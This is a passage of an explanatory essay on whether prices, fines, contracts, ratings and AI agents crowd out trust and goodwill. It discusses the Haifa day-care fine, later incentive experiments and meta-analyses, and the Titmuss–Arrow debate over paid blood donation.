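# Formal Coordination Tools, Trust and AI: When Contracts, Prices and Optimizers Displace Social Practices

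## What formal coordination tools, trust and crowding out are

A formal coordination tool is an explicit device for getting people to cooperate, such as a price, a fine, a contract, a rating or a matching algorithm. These tools let people who have no particular reason to trust one another work together, lend, rent and trade. Much cooperation relies instead on trust, favours and friendship. Economists have argued over whether formal tools weaken these informal arrangements since at least the early 1970s, when the British social researcher Richard Titmuss published *The Gift Relationship*, a book about blood donation. Software that can search, bargain and enforce agreements on a person's behalf has made the question more pressing.

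### One service, arranged four ways

Suppose a parent works late on Thursdays and a neighbour minds the child from five until seven as a favour. The neighbour likes the child, and the parent drove her to the hospital in the spring and will probably help her again. Neither keeps an exact count, and either might take offence if the other did. Returning favours in this way is a social practice, meaning a shared, continuing way of dealing with one another.

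The parent could instead pay her fifteen dollars an hour. The neighbour can then weigh the fee against other uses of her evening, and the parent can compare her with the student across the road. A fine lets the parent make a similar calculation about being late. If the parent owes ten dollars for each quarter of an hour past seven, the parent can decide whether staying out longer is worth the charge. Some day-care centres in Haifa once fined parents who came late.

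Or the two could sign a contract that fixes the hours, the fee, the notice for cancelling and who pays for a broken window. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory lists regulating future actions as an important reason for drawing up contracts, but no contract can regulate all of them. If the child runs a fever or the parent's train stops in a tunnel, the contract may have no clause that applies. Economists call an agreement that leaves some circumstances or duties unspecified an incomplete contract. Most contracts are incomplete, according to a PBS report on Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 economics prize. Since nobody can foresee everything, a contract has to specify who decides when the parties cannot agree.

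Even someone who could foresee every situation could not write some duties into a contract, because nobody knows how to specify what it takes to be kind to a tired four-year-old. Only goodwill can fill these gaps. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a survey of research on incentives, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) describe how social norms support exchange where complete contracts are missing. A contract that weakened the neighbour's goodwill would therefore weaken something it depends on.

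An app could also arrange the babysitting. It would list the sitters within a mile, match one to the parent by algorithm, and collect a star rating afterwards. The neighbour would then have another reason to be careful, because other families would see her rating.

These arrangements take effort to set up, and the favour takes very little. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that a market transaction requires finding someone to deal with, telling them the terms, bargaining, drawing up the contract and checking that the other side keeps it. Coase (1988), in *The Firm, the Market, and the Law*, recalls that economists came to call these transaction costs, and that he had used them to explain why firms exist. A firm takes over work that separate people could have traded on the market when organising it inside the firm costs less than trading. Similar reasoning applies to the neighbour, since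 the parent doesn't have to search for someone who lives next door, and two hours of childcare are hardly worth negotiating over. Favours may survive partly because the formal alternatives have been too much trouble for small things, though this is presumably not the only reason, since people also do favours for friends who could easily hire someone.

### Trust and assurance

The parent relies on the neighbour in every version of the story, but for different reasons. In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi and Yamagishi (1994) distinguished trust from assurance. Assurance is the perception that a partner will cooperate because of her incentives. Trust, in their usage, is a bias in how one judges a partner about whom one has incomplete information. A parent who expects the sitter to arrive because a missed evening would ruin her five-star average has assurance.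 One can tell the two apart by asking whether the parent would still expect the sitter to arrive if there were no fee or ratings.

Everyday language blurs the distinction between trust and assurance. According to the Nobel Prize material, contracts help people be "cooperative and trusting" when they might otherwise be neither, but much of what a contract provides is assurance. *Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?* applies the distinction to the internet, where designers can build in assurance to limit uncertainty or leave enough risk for trust to develop.

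Assurance can come from informal ties as well as formal tools. Yamagishi and Yamagishi were describing long-standing, committed relationships in which each side's cooperation is already safe, and they hypothesised that trust helps people leave such relationships when there are better opportunities elsewhere. The neighbour on a close-knit street may turn up because everyone would hear about it if she didn't. A contract or rating that replaced gossip would substitute one kind of assurance for another. It might also make people more willing to deal with strangers, and so raise generalized trust, which is trust in strangers rather than in particular people one knows.

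Philosophers usually hold that trusting someone takes more than a favourable estimate of what she will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* summarises Annette Baier's view that to trust someone is to rely on her to act out of goodwill, and not from fear or by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out her test, which is that people can be betrayed only by someone they trusted, whereas an alarm clock that breaks can merely disappoint its owner. The entry adds that a guarantee would remove the need for trust, and that past some threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust her. For example, a parent who puts a camera in the neighbour's living room has more assurance but trusts the neighbour less, whatever the camera shows.

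Baier's critics object that people seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. On Russell Hardin's rival account, a person can be trustworthy out of self-interest, because she wants the relationship to continue and so treats the other's interests as part of her own. A sitter who looks after a family because she wants to keep it as a customer could then count as trustworthy, which nearly erases the distinction between trust and assurance. The worry about formal tools depends on that distinction, because people fear losing the willingness to rely on another person's goodwill when that person could let them down. This is what "trust" means in the debate.

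### Whether incentives and goodwill add up

Standard incentive design allows for people acting out of goodwill, but it assumes, usually implicitly, that paying them does not change that goodwill. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this the separability assumption. Under it, the effect of an incentive does not depend on how much people already care, nor does the effect of their caring depend on the incentive.

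Their model makes the assumption exact. In a version simplified for the neighbour, she will mind the child for another hour as long as her motive for that hour outweighs the trouble. Let *s* be the payment per hour, and let λ₀ be the strength of her unpaid goodwill, expressed in dollars per hour. Under separability,

motive = *s* + λ₀

and an offer of eight dollars adds eight to whatever was there before. The general version lets the payment act on the goodwill itself. For any payment above zero,

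motive = *s* + λ₀(1 + λc + λm*s*)

The term λc is the effect of paying her at all, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call categorical, and λm is the effect that grows with each dollar, which they call marginal. Separability is the special case in which both are zero.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the neighbour's goodwill is worth ten dollars an hour, that a payment of any size halves it (λc = −0.5), and that λm is zero. Her motive is 10 when she is unpaid. At three dollars an hour it is 3 + 5 = 8, so she does less than she did unpaid. At eight dollars an hour it is 8 + 5 = 13, so she does more than she did unpaid. Under separability, it would be 8 + 10 = 18.

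Crowding out happens when a formal tool weakens a person's own motive to cooperate, or weakens trust. Both payments crowd out half of the neighbour's goodwill, but only the three-dollar payment produces what Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call strong crowding out, where the incentive reduces the behaviour it rewards. Separability can also fail through crowding in, where the tool strengthens the motive or the trust, and payment and goodwill together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. Because the crowding terms multiply λ₀, someone with no goodwill responds exactly as the textbook predicts, and the most generous people can lose the most goodwill.

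One reason to doubt separability is that people read meaning into payments. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare payments with presents. Economists know that cash lets the recipient choose best, yet few give their friends cash at the holidays, because a present also expresses something about the giver and the relationship. The neighbour may infer from an offer of fifteen dollars that the parent would rather not owe her anything, or that Thursday evenings are now a job. She may also dislike feeling managed. But she could equally take the money as thanks. Kranton (2021), reviewing Samuel Bowles's *The Moral Economy*, reports his conclusion that policy makers who attend to these interactions can make incentives and social norms complements. The theory does not make crowding out inevitable, and whether λc is positive or negative in a given setting is an empirical question.

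### Care, motive and practice

People who worry about crowding out can have different losses in mind. Underhill (2019), in *Money That Costs Too Much*, criticizes legal scholars for tending to look only for incentives that backfire outright. She separates effects on behaviour from harms to autonomy and to values. In the neighbour's case, it helps to distinguish the care she gives, the motive and trust behind it, and the practice of asking and helping.

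The neighbour may give less care. To show that a formal tool caused the decline, a researcher has to measure the behaviour before and after the tool is introduced and compare it with behaviour in similar places that didn't get the tool, preferably after assigning the tool at random. The researcher should measure more than the contracted hours. Underhill notes that incentives can also affect how well people perform, how long they keep going, and what they do in related unpaid activities. If the neighbour still comes on Thursdays but spends the time on her phone, and no longer takes in the parcels, a tally of childcare hours won't show the change.

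Such a tally doesn't show a loss of motive or trust when the care continues. In the invented example, the neighbour paid eight dollars an hour gives more care than before, though her goodwill has halved. Underhill calls a real fall in the inner motive absolute crowding out. In relative crowding out, as she defines it, the payment becomes the main reason for acting, so the person would act with or without the goodwill. A neighbour paid forty dollars an hour may be as fond of the child as ever, but the payment still affects trust because the parent can no longer find out whether she is.

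Researchers have to infer motives because they cannot observe them directly. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare what people do under an incentive with what its effect on costs and benefits alone would predict. Another method is to withdraw the payment. If the neighbour returns to her old habits, the payment had changed only how she saw the situation. If she does not, she may have acquired new preferences, although Bowles and Polanía-Reyes caution that other explanations are generally possible. Evidence about trust has to come from situations where one person could let another down without penalty, such as the evening of the stopped train, or from games and questionnaires that imitate them. Losing a motive is not always bad. Underhill points out that incentives may displace prejudice as well as kindness, and a neighbour who helps only families like her own might serve the street better if she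 were paid.

If the care does not get worse, whether the lost motive matters depends on the kind of value it had. Something has instrumental value because of what it brings about, and intrinsic value for its own sake. If all the value were instrumental, a tool that delivered the same results would leave nothing to regret. Trust has instrumental value because it covers the gaps in contracts and saves the cost of writing them. Its intrinsic value is less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that trust may be worthwhile in itself as a sign of respect, at least where it is justified, but calls the point speculative because philosophers have written so little about it. *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust* (Cohen 2023) is part of a book-length defence of trust as a moral relation in which one person relies on another's commitments. The usual account explains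 trust in terms of expectations and probabilities.

A practice can disappear even when the tool works as intended. Suppose the app provides every child on the street with a competent sitter on time, and nobody thinks worse of anybody. Neighbours have stopped asking one another for help, however, and after a few years newcomers do not know that they could ask. A childcare survey would show no decline. The neighbour's λ₀ may be unchanged, but there is no longer any occasion to act on it. Records of visits, favours and borrowed ladders could show that the practice has gone, if somebody kept them before it disappeared. It is harder to show that people valued the practice for its own sake. A researcher could ask whether they would want it back if the service stayed equally good and cheap, or observe whether some of them keep it up at some sacrifice. Even clear evidence that they valued it this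 way would not settle whether the practice was good, which needs an ethical argument, because people have also valued some bad practices for their own sake.

### Why AI agents raise the question

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for a person, its principal, for example by searching, negotiating or making agreements. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that transaction costs come from learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and that agents could do all of this at very low cost. They expect agents to replace human effort and human intermediaries, and to lower the threshold of what is "worth doing" so that people attempt things nobody would have bothered with before. Their examples include housing, hiring and home repair markets, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

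Neighbors wouldn't spend an evening drafting terms for two hours of childcare. But two AI agents could agree in seconds on the fee, the penalty for lateness and what happens if the child has a fever, then monitor whether both sides comply. Some researchers already propose that agents bargain over everyday conflicts. If people relied on goodwill only because formal terms took too much effort, agents would remove that reason.

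Delegating to AI agents also favours formal terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of bargaining between language-model agents, treats an agent's promises as cheap talk, meaning that nothing holds the agent to them, because people can start and stop agents at will and an agent may have no stable reputation to protect. The neighbour's agent therefore has much less reason to trust a promise from the parent's agent than the neighbour has to trust the parent. The paper proposes contracts as one remedy.

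People can keep running a solitary errand they enjoy even when they no longer need to, but a favour depends on somebody asking for it. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) address the worry about vanishing practices in slides for a talk on *The Coasean Singularity?*. They cite the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's essay on going out to buy envelopes, an errand he enjoyed for itself, and conclude that in future people will buy envelopes only because they want to. This doesn't extend to favours, because a neighbour who would gladly mind a child on Thursday has no chance to help once the parent's agent has booked a sitter.

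## The Haifa day-care fine and what later studies of incentives found

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested whether a small fine would make parents collect their children on time from private day-care centres in Haifa. Lateness roughly doubled in the centres that introduced the fine and stayed high after they withdrew it. This is the best-known field evidence that a formal tool can backfire. Economists still disagree about the reason, and studies of other incentives have found effects ranging from strong crowding out to none.

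### The experiment

The ten centres closed at 4 p.m. The contract parents signed gave the opening hours but had no clause about lateness. Teachers took turns waiting with any child whose parent was late. Parents rarely arrived after 4:30.

Gneezy and Rustichini first recorded late arrivals for four weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted notice of a fine of 10 new Israeli shekels (NIS), then about $2.70, for each child still there after 4:10. These centres withdrew the fine without explanation at the start of week 17, and the researchers kept recording until week 20. The other four centres never had a fine.

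The fine was small. Parents already paid NIS 1,400 a month for each child, a babysitter earned NIS 15 to 20 an hour, and the penalty for illegal parking was NIS 75. Parents could not expect to avoid it, because the staff wrote down who was late and the centre added the fines to the monthly bill. The money went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed late got none of it.

Averaging the paper's figures for each centre gives the following numbers of late pick-ups per centre per week:

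| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (fine withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fined centres had about 34 children each, or around 170 pick-ups in a five-day week. Late pick-ups therefore rose from about one in twenty to about one in nine, and most parents came on time throughout.

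Late pick-ups took a few weeks to rise after the fine was introduced. The six centres averaged only 6.5 in the first week, though the control centres also had fewer than usual that week. The average then climbed to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2, and from week 9 to week 16 it was about 18.5. Withdrawing the fine therefore changed almost nothing. The average rose from 16.4 during the fine to 18.7 afterwards mostly because the first figure includes the low early weeks.

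Ten centres is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be chance. Lateness rose more in every fined centre than in any control centre. If the fine had no effect, choosing the fined centres at random would produce that pattern only once in 210 times. The experiment cannot show how often fines backfire elsewhere, and Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that fines always do. They expect that a large enough fine would have worked. They also mention that many American day-care centres charge steep late fees that grow with the delay, and that these centres seem to have few late parents.

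### Two explanations for the rise

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and conclude that their data cannot refute either. One is that parents learned something about the owner. The original contract was incomplete, so parents could only guess what would happen if they were late too often.

The economists describe this as a game. An owner is either severe and able to expel a child, or mild and able to impose nothing worse than a fine. Parents don't know which type she is and consider both equally likely. A parent would rather pay the fine than arrive on time, but would much rather do either than have the child expelled. Since owners prefer to avoid acting against parents, both types put up with a moderate amount of lateness. Parents don't exceed that amount because doing so might provoke a severe owner. When an owner introduces a fine, parents conclude that she is mild, since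 a severe owner would have expelled somebody. They then come as late as suits them, and they continue after the fine ends because they still believe she is mild.

This explains both why lateness rose and why it stayed high. It fits the timing less well, because parents in the game switch to the maximum delay at once. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that real parents gradually tested how much lateness the centre would tolerate. The game also assumes that owners choose to impose the fine, whereas in Haifa the researchers made that choice.

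The other explanation is that the fine turned a duty into a purchase. Parents had seen the teacher's waiting as generosity that they should not exploit. Once waiting had a price, they saw it as a service, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. To explain why lateness stayed high afterwards, Gneezy and Rustichini add another norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". They therefore use three norms to explain three facts, which they admit is not ideal.

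Another experiment by the same researchers gives the price explanation some support. They paid students NIS 60 to take part and gave them fifty questions from an IQ test. One group also earned NIS 0.10 for each correct answer, two other groups earned NIS 1 or NIS 3, and a fourth heard nothing about extra money. The students who earned NIS 0.10 per answer did worst, below even those who earned nothing extra. A tiny payment evidently affects people differently from no payment, and learning about a hidden penalty can't explain the difference here because there was none.

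The most famous example of crowding out may not be an example of it, because only one of these explanations involves crowding out. If the price explanation is right, the fine did displace a motive to be considerate. In the game, however, the parents are entirely selfish and are punctual only because they fear an unspecified penalty. The fine replaced that vague threat with a mild one, which weakened the owner's assurance that parents would come on time but didn't change anyone's goodwill.

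Gneezy and Rustichini also raise a third possibility, that parents have less reason to hurry when they expect others to be late, because a teacher who is already waiting for one child loses little by waiting for a second. The fine may have moved the centres from having few late parents to having many, and removing it would not move them back.

Several tests could show whether parents came late more often because the fine taught them that nothing worse would happen or because they treated it as a price. If a centre told parents from the outset that a fine was the worst they could face, introducing it would teach them nothing, so lateness should rise only if the price explanation is right. A change of owner would cancel what parents had learned about the old one, but it might not change a habit of treating the extra time as a service. If parents treat the fine as a price, it should also matter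 who gets the money, since they can hardly buy one person's time by paying someone else. Researchers could also measure how considerate people are before the fine is introduced and see whether the considerate ones respond differently.

### Later tests of the fine

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centres over 18 weeks and recorded lateness for each family. This time the managers had agreed to take calls about the study from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who had suggested changes to its design. Lateness again rose in the six fined centres and stayed flat in the other four. After the fine ended, lateness in the fined centres rose further, this time by a statistically significant amount. The original result therefore held in a second experiment, although the same two researchers ran both.

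The increase was largest in families that had already been late most often. This is only weak evidence against the lost-goodwill explanation. In the model that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use, people with more goodwill have more to lose, but past lateness is a poor measure of consideration, since a parent may be late because of a long commute. The follow-up mentions that the centres belonged to an organisation that recommended either no fine or a fine of NIS 10. Parents who knew this had little reason to fear a harsher penalty, which would weaken the learning explanation, but it is unclear how many knew.

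An attempt to reproduce the effect in surveys failed. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked how they would behave. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine. Their answers did not show the change in social and moral attitudes that the price explanation requires, and they returned to their original answers when the imagined fine ended. But these respondents had no child to collect and no teacher to face, and they may simply have reasoned that fines are meant to deter.

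A laboratory experiment gives the price explanation its best support. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, offered participants a contract to carry out a task and paid them as soon as they accepted. Anyone who then broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Depending on the version, they paid the partner nothing, a low fine, or a fine proportional to the extra work.

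On average, participants performed equally well in all three versions because two opposite effects cancelled out. The fines caused strong crowding out among people whom a separate measure had classed as considerate of others, while more selfish people responded to the price and kept the contract more often. In a fourth version the fine went to the experimenter, so participants could not regard it as compensation for the partner, and considerate people kept the contract more often than before. The day-care fine, like the fines in the earlier versions, went to the other party to the contract, though not to the teacher who had to wait.

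Fines can also improve punctuality. Chen, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2021), in *When a nudge is (not) enough*, invited undergraduates to sessions at nine in the morning on two consecutive days, without telling them that the study was about their arrival times. Before the second day, they offered some students a reward for being on time and warned others of a penalty for being late. Both incentives worked. Only a minority of the students had been punctual to begin with, although nearly all of them valued punctuality. In Haifa, about 95% of pick-ups had been on time before the fine, so there was more good behaviour that an incentive could displace. Late students, unlike late parents in Haifa, were also not keeping a teacher they knew from going home.

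### The presence of an incentive and its size

If a small fine has failed, a day-care centre's best response depends on whether the crowding out is categorical, meaning that any fine causes it, or marginal, meaning that it grows with the fine.

Suppose consideration for the teacher motivates a parent to be on time as strongly as saving NIS 16 would. The table applies the formula from the previous section to three fines. In the middle column, any fine, whatever its size, removes three quarters of that consideration (λc = −0.75). In the last column, each shekel of the fine removes a twentieth of it (λm = −0.05).

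| Fine (NIS) | Total motive under separability | With categorical crowding out | With marginal crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 26 | 14 | 18 |
| 20 | 36 | 24 | 20 |

Suppose that staying longer at work is worth NIS 15 to her. Without a fine she comes on time. With categorical crowding out, a fine of NIS 10 makes her late and a fine of NIS 20 makes her punctual again, so the centre should charge either a substantial fine or none. With marginal crowding out she is never late, but each extra shekel of fine adds only a fifth of a shekel to her motive to be punctual, so raising the fine has little effect.

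Because the Haifa study used a single fine, its results fit both categorical and marginal crowding out. Either would produce the rise in lateness, though marginal crowding out would do so only if each shekel destroyed more than a shekel's worth of goodwill. The formula also doesn't explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed in week 16. With the fine back at zero, the parent's motive should return to its original value of 16, so she must have learned something or changed her preferences.

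An experiment that varies the size of an incentive can measure both forms. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use one by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala, in which 192 German students decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. Without a bonus, purely selfish students would have given 25 units, but the students gave 37 on average. A low bonus for the largest contributor made no significant difference. A high bonus raised the average to 53, but purely selfish students would then have given 50, so the amount students gave beyond self-interest fell from 12 units to 3.

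From a line through the results for the two bonuses, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that each unit of bonus added 0.31 to contributions, compared with 0.42 under separability, a marginal crowding out of 26 per cent. Extending the line to a bonus near zero gives a contribution of 34.55 units, below the 37.04 that students gave with no bonus. By this estimate, the mere presence of a bonus removed about 21 per cent of the 12 units that students had given beyond the selfish amount. Both percentages assume that contributions rise in a straight line with the bonus. A researcher who compared only the contributions of 37 and 53 would have reported that the bonus worked and missed the crowding out.

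Fines can also strengthen, or "crowd in", social motives. Juan Camilo Cardenas ran a game in which Colombian villagers who depended on a shared natural resource chose how much to take from an imaginary one, with no limit. Without a fine, they took 44 per cent less than selfish players would have. With a small fine for taking too much, they took 55 per cent less than selfish players would have under the same fine. Raising the fine further had almost no effect. Cardenas concluded that the fine mattered as a signal, because it alerted villagers that they were sharing something. Parents in Haifa might treat a fine as a price while villagers in Colombia treat a fine of the same size as a reminder, so it is hard to predict from the amount how people will interpret it.

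### Paying people who already give

The hardest part of such studies is knowing what people would have done under separability. Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, solved this by capping the incentive. They had 2,058 villagers in northern Senegal play two donation games. In the unpaid game, each person received CFA 1,200, about two dollars or half a day's farm wage, and could give any part of it to a mosque, school or health facility chosen by the village chief. In the paid game, each person started with CFA 1,000 and received another 200 if they gave at least 200.

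Someone who would give CFA 500 anyway collects the bonus without doing anything differently, and has the same CFA 1,200 in total to divide. Giving more than 500 earns her nothing extra. Under separability she should therefore give 500 in both games.

The payment raised the smallest gifts and reduced many of the others. People who gave less than CFA 200 in the unpaid game increased their average gift from 65 to 246 in the paid game, as one would expect if they wanted the bonus. Among those who had given between 200 and 1,000, the average fell by 13 per cent, from 441 to 386.

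The fall was much larger for people who played the unpaid game first. They gave about CFA 88 less when the bonus was added, although some of this may reflect people giving less in any second game. When the paid game came first, giving differed little between the two games. Lancker and colleagues conclude that introducing payments is risky where people already give voluntarily, and that the harm largely fades when payment stops, unlike in Haifa.

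The fall may have other explanations. Interviewers were supposed to toss a coin to decide the order of the games, but 69 per cent of participants played the unpaid game first, and the researchers suspect that some interviewers skipped the toss. However, the fall was about the same size, CFA 60, among people whose interviewers had split the two orders more evenly. Participants also had less cash in hand at the start of the paid game and gave about 40 per cent of the maximum in both games, so a habit of giving a fixed share would produce a similar fall. Lancker and colleagues answer that such a habit would produce a fall whichever game came first, but the fall appeared mainly in one order.

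They also found that the most generous people reduced their gifts most, as the theory predicts. This result is harder to interpret, because anyone who happened to give an unusually large amount in one game would tend to give less in the other, with or without a bonus. The link was about equally strong whichever game came first, which is what chance variation would produce, although the researchers report that it remained after they checked for bias.

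Payments may be less likely to crowd out generosity when people also have selfish reasons to act. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025), in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, assume that people enjoy showing that they care about others. Giving to charity without being paid sends a clear signal of this, and a payment makes that signal less clear because onlookers may think the donor did it for the money. Getting vaccinated is an unclear signal even without a payment, since the person may only be protecting herself, so paying her should not crowd out her concern for others. The results of their experiment supported this prediction.

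Payments can do harm in other ways, however. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 American adults who were hesitant about vaccines. One in seven were willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but declined it when asked to consider a payment. The prospect of payment also lowered the share who thought the vaccine safe by 9 percentage points. Perhaps they reasoned that nobody pays people to take something harmless. That could happen with any unfamiliar product, however mixed people's motives are, and it doesn't depend on payment spoiling a signal of generosity.

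That experiment measured what people said they would do, which a much larger field experiment shows can be misleading. In *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination*, Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2026) offered some of 5,324 Swedish adults about $20 to have a COVID-19 booster within 30 days, and followed everyone's vaccination records. In that time, 45 per cent of those offered the money had the booster, compared with 32 per cent of those offered nothing. After 22 months the gap was still 8.6 percentage points, and the payment did not make people less likely to have another booster a year later. Yet participants' stated intentions suggested that most of the incentives in the study would have no effect and that one, a donation to charity, would backfire.

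Vaccine-hesitant Swedes responded to the payments too. The American result may therefore reflect how people answer questions more than what they do. The same doubt applies to the day-care survey, where respondents predicted that a fine would make them punctual.

### Why the reviews disagree

Psychologists and economists have each pooled large numbers of experiments and reached different conclusions. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies. Many of them measured free choice, meaning whether participants continued an activity when they no longer had to. On this measure, people rewarded for taking part scored 0.40 standard deviations lower than people who were not rewarded. The difference was 0.36 for completing the task and 0.28 for doing it well. Rewards reduced self-reported interest less, by 0.15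 for taking part and 0.17 for completing the task. Praise raised free-choice activity by 0.33. Tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students.

*Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) combines 1,568 estimates from 44 experimental studies in economics journals. The outcomes included school grades, scores in games, output at work and charitable acts such as giving blood. To make these outcomes comparable, the paper converts each estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely performance follows the incentive when other recorded factors are held fixed. The average partial correlation was 0.046.

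Even this figure was probably too high. A small, imprecise study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if journals and researchers favour significant results, the imprecise studies that are published will tend to report large effects. Cala and colleagues found this pattern and used it to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Most of their methods gave a correlation of about 0.02, which would account for less than a tenth of one per cent of the remaining variation in performance. The effect was slightly larger in laboratory experiments, at 0.07, and close to zero in field experiments.

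These two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Deci and colleagues studied motive, often measuring it after the reward had ended, while Cala and colleagues studied how performance responded to the money. A payment can weaken someone's own motive and still lead her to do more work, as it did with the neighbour who earned eight dollars an hour. A near-zero effect on performance could mean that the money motivated people but displaced an equal amount of goodwill, or that it barely affected them at all. Cala and colleagues add that rewards may distract people from the task, and that the studies may measure performance badly.

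The reviews also use different standards of comparison. Cala and colleagues compare performance with and without an incentive, so they would count the high bonus for the German students as a success. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, who surveyed 50 experimental studies, compare behaviour with what selfish people would have done, and count the same bonus as crowding out. They warn that it is difficult to say how common crowding out is in an ordinary economy, because the games they looked at were about sharing and helping, where people have some goodwill to lose. Averaging across people can also hide crowding out. In the laboratory test of the fine, considerate and selfish people moved in opposite directions, so a review that recorded only the average would have shown no effect.

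Publication bias may distort findings in economics and psychology in opposite directions, because economists expect incentives to work and psychologists have long expected rewards to undermine motivation. Cala and colleagues estimate that positive, significant results in economics were almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. They also report that none of the psychological reviews corrects for publication bias, so the effects in Deci and colleagues' review may be too large, but without a correction the size of the error is unknown.

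Some disagreement remains even among studies that measure people at the same stage. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, pooled experiments in which 2,894 farmers, fishers and other users of natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conservation, some of them for payment. Like Deci and colleagues, they looked at behavior after the rewards ended. They found that payments increased conservation on average and that people did not conserve less once the payments had stopped. They also found no sign of more crowding out where conservation benefits only outsiders than where it benefits the people doing it, a difference one might expect if mixed motives protect goodwill.

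Part of the explanation may be that people who live off a forest or fishery have practical reasons to conserve it, and these are more likely to last after payments end than the enjoyment of a puzzle is. The experiments may also be too artificial to detect the harm. Vorlaufer and colleagues question how well such games measure crowding out and how far the results apply outside them. A few rounds of a game with visiting researchers may have little effect on habits that could change under a real scheme that pays the same households year after year.

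## Paid blood and the value of giving

Most research on incentives measures whether paying people to do something makes them do more or less of it. The dispute over paid blood, now more than fifty years old, is also about a harder case: hospitals might get all the blood they need by paying for it, but people might still lose something they valued when they stopped giving it.

### Titmuss, Arrow and Singer

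In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where blood donors got a cup of tea, with the United States, where many got cash. He estimated in *The Gift of Blood* (1971), an essay drawn from the book, that paid donors supplied about half of American blood and plasma in the mid-1960s. Most of the rest came from people replacing blood that they or a relative had used, or building up credit in case they needed some. Only 7 per cent came from people who simply gave it to strangers.

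Part of Titmuss's case was about safety. No laboratory test could then detect hepatitis in donated blood, so patients depended on donors to be honest about past illness, and a donor who needs the money has a reason to lie. He cites a study of 68 heart-surgery patients in which 53 per cent of those who received almost entirely commercial blood caught hepatitis, while none of those who received almost entirely volunteers' blood did. The two groups' blood came from different regions, which may account for some of the gap.

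In his review *Blood and Thunder* (1971), the economist Robert Solow accepted that paid donors made transfusions more dangerous. He also thought the British system more efficient than the American one. Both countries collected roughly three donations a year for every hundred people, but the Americans wasted perhaps ten times as large a share of their blood.

Titmuss went further and claimed that selling blood weakens people's willingness to give it. He thought a British donor was expressing a belief that other people would give blood if she ever needed it. This belief is close to generalized trust, and he thought a market would erode it.

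Kenneth Arrow, another economist, objected in *Gifts and Exchanges* (1972) that a market only adds the option to sell blood, since people who want to give it still can. He saw no evidence that some people selling blood made others less generous, and he asked for a theory of why it should. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Gifts and exchanges*, he traced the hepatitis problem to the donor's reason to lie and saw no other fault in payment. He also thought society should not "use up recklessly the scarce resources of altruistic motivation."

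Solow had similar doubts. He wrote that he had often failed to turn up at his local blood drive, and that the existence of a market in blood had never been a reason. He guessed that Americans had started buying blood because too few people volunteered.

The philosopher Peter Singer defended Titmuss in *Altruism and Commerce* (1973), pointing to trends in three countries. Between 1961 and 1967, donations in England and Wales rose by 31 per cent, while collections fell at the American blood banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors. Japan apparently did not pay donors until 1951, but when Titmuss was writing, the country was buying 98 per cent of its blood and was desperately short. Singer admitted that such comparisons prove little because the countries differed in many other ways, but he thought they shifted the burden of proof to Arrow.

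Later American history counts against the most pessimistic reading of those trends. According to Healy's *Last Best Gifts*, the main practical effect of Titmuss's book was that the United States reorganised its blood collection around voluntary donors. Decades of buying whole blood had evidently not destroyed Americans' willingness to give it.

Singer's more interesting argument is about what a gift means. Titmuss had asked British donors why they first gave blood, and a young machine operator answered that nobody can get blood from supermarkets, so people have to come forward. Singer thought this woman would have been less likely to give if blood had been for sale. Other donors wrote that they were repaying the health service, or the unknown person whose blood had once saved them.

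Arrow assumes that giving blood is the same act whether or not other people can sell it. On that assumption, someone who can keep, give or sell her blood is at least as well off as someone who can only keep or give it. Singer denies the assumption. Where nobody can buy blood, a donor gives a sick stranger something money could not have bought. Where hospitals pay $35 a pint, as some in New York did in 1966, she saves somebody $35. If that gift means less to her, the market has given her the option to sell but taken away the option to give what money can't buy, and she may be worse off. She also had no say in the change, because other people's sales caused it. Arrow could answer that a pint saves the same life either way, and he would be right about donors who care only about that.

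### What happens when donors receive a reward

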